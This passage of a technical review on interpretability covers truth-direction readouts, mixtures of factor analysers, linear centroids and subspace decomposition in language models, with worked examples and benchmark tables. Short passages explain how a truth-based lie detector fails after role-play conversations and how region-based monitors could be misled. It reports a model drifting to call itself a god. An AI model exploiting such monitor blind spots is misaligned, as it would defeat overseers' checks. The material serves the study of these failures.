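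Perhaps the readout had learned which answer the model was expected to give. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 normally and −1 on opposite day. A direction for the expected answer encodes the product tc, which gives no information about t without c. Fusi and colleagues studied the same kind of nonlinear mixture in the prefrontal cortex.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the readout on examples from both contexts to find a direction that opposite day would not reverse, but longer conversations still reversed it. One was a discussion of the model's consciousness, and in another the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but roughly unchanged for general facts. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they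 were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in one with 4 billion.

The model's own answers changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

The direction as a whole had not reversed, because general facts kept their places and only certain answers moved to the other side. Giving each conversation its own direction would not solve this, because within one conversation the same direction classifies statements about sound waves correctly and statements about chakras incorrectly. The direction might also have always meant something closer to "fits the role I am playing" than to "true", in which case the original label was wrong. Lampinen and colleagues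 favour role play as the explanation. Either way, a lie detector built on this readout would fail in the conversations where it was most needed.

Steering was also unreliable. Pushing the activity along one direction made the model say yes in an empty context and in the consciousness conversation, but no after the chakra conversation. The study covers few conversations. It also measured the true and false answers after they appeared in the text, so it doesn't show that these representations caused the model's behaviour.

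### Regions with their own subspaces

Instead of one list of directions for every input, a model of the activity can have a different short list for each part of activity space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), an older statistical method:

1. Collect activity patterns from one layer and choose K starting centres by k-means clustering.
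2. Give each region k a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ. The R columns of Wₖ are the directions in which activity varies around that centre.
3. Assume that each pattern x comes from one region, as x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε. The R numbers in z give the position within the region, and ε is noise, independent for each unit.
4. Adjust the centres, the matrices, the noise and the overall share πₖ of each region until the recorded patterns are as probable as possible.
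5. For a new pattern, calculate the probability that it belongs to each region, then its position z there.

If N is the Gaussian density and Ψ holds the noise variances, the probability in step 5 is

p(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ), where Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The pattern is then approximately its region's centre plus a local offset, x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

For example, suppose there are two units and two equally common regions, each with one local direction, and the noise variance is 1. The new pattern is (6, 3).

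| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (1, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Local direction W | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Pattern minus centre | (5, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Squared distance, scaled by the region's spread | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| Probability | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Region A varies widely along the first unit, so a displacement of 5 from its centre is ordinary, while B hardly varies along that unit. K-means would still put the pattern in B, because B's centre is closer. For region A, the best estimate of z is 3 × 5 / (1 + 9) = 1.5, and the reconstruction is (1, 2) + 1.5 × (3, 0) = (5.5, 2).

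The axes inside a region are again arbitrary, because for any rotation Q, replacing W with WQ and z with Qᵀz gives the same reconstruction and the same probabilities. With ten local directions, the method identifies a ten-dimensional subspace but no particular axes within it. Only the noise term depends on the units' own axes, as in the factor analysis that Sadtler and colleagues applied to the motor cortex.

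### What the regions capture

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on activity from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per model. Every region had rank 10, and each model learned from 100 million activity patterns.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Moving activity towards the centre of the genre region promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", while moving it along the region's local directions promoted words for fantasy, television or detective stories. Another rotation of these directions would fit equally well, so the labels describe one possible set of axes. Larger concepts spread over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

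They used a benchmark to test whether the method could locate information that the model uses. The benchmark changes one piece of information inside a model and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Three tasks concern an entity's continent, language or country, and the fourth concerns the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DBM is a supervised method that learns which axes to select, and DAS is a supervised method that learns a rotation for the target information.

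| Model and task | Principal components | Autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
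| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the autoencoders on every task, but the comparison favours it because its scores come from small mixtures of 25 to 250 regions trained on the benchmark's own prompts, not from the large general-purpose mixtures.

It is also unclear how much the separate regions contributed. On the continent, language and country tasks, a single factor analyser with one centre did as well as the mixture. On multiple choice it scored only about 35%, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But the single analyser had the same rank as one region of the mixture, so it had far fewer directions in total. Principal components, which also use the same axes for every input, came close to the mixture on multiple choice in Gemma and beat it in Llama.

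In the steering tests, Shafran and colleagues moved activity part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of autoencoder features. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method still did better, and adding more regions did not consistently help.

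These tests used only the centres, so they don't show that the local subspaces are useful for steering. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *MAxBench*, which compared ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. They sampled points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activity towards those points and scored the resulting text. Subspaces with their own centre did better than single directions or subspaces through the origin, though no method consistently beat prompting. Most of the advantage of these subspaces came from the centre rather than the choice of directions.

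### Looking for features in the map

A region can also be defined by what the network does there. In a ReLU network, each input turns some units on and leaves the rest at zero. The network applies the same linear map plus a constant, f(x) = Ax + c, to all inputs that turn on the same units, and the map changes when a unit switches on or off.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose looking for features in these local maps instead of in the activity alone (*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*). They summarise each map by adding up the rows of A, and call the result a centroid. These centroids are different from the centres in MFA, which are averages of activity. They hypothesise that features are directions in the space of centroids.

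For positive inputs, the small network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) returns the larger of the two coordinates. Its centroid is (1, 0) when x₁ is larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is larger. The inputs (30, 10) and (3, 2.9) are far apart but have the same centroid, because the network returns x₁ for both. Moving from (3, 2.9) to the nearby input (2.9, 3) changes the centroid, because x₂ is then larger.

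The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Walker and colleagues trained image classifiers on coloured pictures of clothes, varying how well the colour predicted the type of clothing. A probe could recover the colour from the classifiers' activity even when colour was useless for the task, but could recover it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. This addresses the problem in the monkeys' dots task, where experimenters could decode a colour that had little influence on the choice.

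Other results are suggestive. On a ten-class set of photographs, features from sparse autoencoders trained on centroids classified new images better than features from autoencoders trained on activity. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron already known to predict the word "an" ranked in about the top 0.2% of its layer when neurons were scored by how much changing them alters the centroid. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text was better at separating true from false statements when it used centroids, but it may still be measuring likelihood rather than truth.

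The centroid leaves out much of the map it summarizes. With two outputs, a map that copies its two inputs and a map that swaps them both have the centroid (1, 1). Because it sums over outputs, the centroid also depends on the output's native axes. Rotating the copying map's output by 45 degrees changes its centroid from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), although the next layer could undo the rotation. De Varda and colleagues found the residual stream's axes only slightly better than random ones, so there is little reason to prefer a sum along those axes when a component writes to the stream. The local linear map is also only an approximation for transformers, because their nonlinearities are smooth. Walker and colleagues put the overhead of extracting centroids at 10% to 15%, but in the Llama experiment extraction took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for ordinary activity.

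### Fixed subspaces with changing contents

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, keep the same subspaces for every input but let their contents vary. They argue that many features exclude one another, as the previous word can't be both "the" and "under", and that a model can safely store such features in superposition within one subspace. Features that occur together need perpendicular subspaces, on their account.

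The method rotates the activity, divides the new coordinates into blocks and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each pattern and its nearest neighbour within each block. These distances are small when a block holds one group of mutually exclusive features, because its patterns fall on a few lines, but grow when it mixes two groups and the patterns spread out over their combinations. If two blocks share too much information, the method merges them. In a toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the two perpendicular subspaces that held the two groups of features.

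In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between inputs. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, and groups of similar autoencoder features averaged 0.56. Blocks of native units scored 0.21, the same as blocks of randomly rotated axes. Each block contained many units, so this result is weak evidence about single units. The 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these same tests.

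In layer 4, one subspace held the current word, another the previous word, a third the position in the text and a fourth the topic. Most subspaces kept the same role across inputs, but some changed roles when a particular pattern appeared in the text. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the method also found separate subspaces for facts given in the text and facts the model had already learned. After reading that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model could repeat "Literature" or recall "Physics". Swapping one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted the recalled answer but not the copied one, while a 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying.

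Fixed subspaces make it much easier to compare inputs, because the previous word is always represented in the same subspace. But they require the perpendicular structure to exist throughout the layer. Johnston and colleagues found that the value subspaces in monkey brains were only partly separate, so a strict division would have missed what they shared.

### What the extra flexibility costs

In Llama, each MFA region needs a centre and ten directions of 4,096 numbers each. With 32,000 regions, that comes to about 1.4 billion numbers for a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 1.1 billion for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents. The autoencoders had a lower reconstruction error than MFA in eight of 12 comparisons, although at 32,000 regions each method had the lower error on two of the four layers.

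The results also depend on the number of regions and the rank, which researchers have to choose. Using more regions made each one narrower, especially in Gemma. Starting from fully random centres often led to worse solutions than starting from k-means. Every region had rank 10 for practical reasons, although some regions presumably vary in more ways than others.

Inputs are harder to compare when they fall in different regions. In the two-region example, a local coordinate of 1.5 in region A means that the first unit is 4.5 above its centre, but in region B it means that the second unit is. A monitor that tracked one coordinate across a conversation would need to identify the region at every step, and neighbouring regions with related meanings share no axes.

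The probabilities can also mislead because they add up to 1 even when no region fits. In the example, the pattern (30, 30) is far from both regions, yet its probability of belonging to B is almost exactly 1. Its reconstruction, (10, 27.2), is off by about 20, so checking the error would reveal the problem. Mixed probabilities can also be misread. As *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) explains, the mixture assumes that one region produced the pattern, so a 50–50 split expresses doubt about which one. It doesn't mean that two concepts are present together, whereas a sum of autoencoder features can represent both at once.

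A more flexible description can also fit structure that contributes little to the model's answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What month is four months after June?" in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found that the model adds months using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary numbers, so a circle of 12 months may not be what it uses to add. Todd and colleagues trained the model to make the number circles more regular, without training it on the answers, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved circles back into the original model, accuracy reached 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most.
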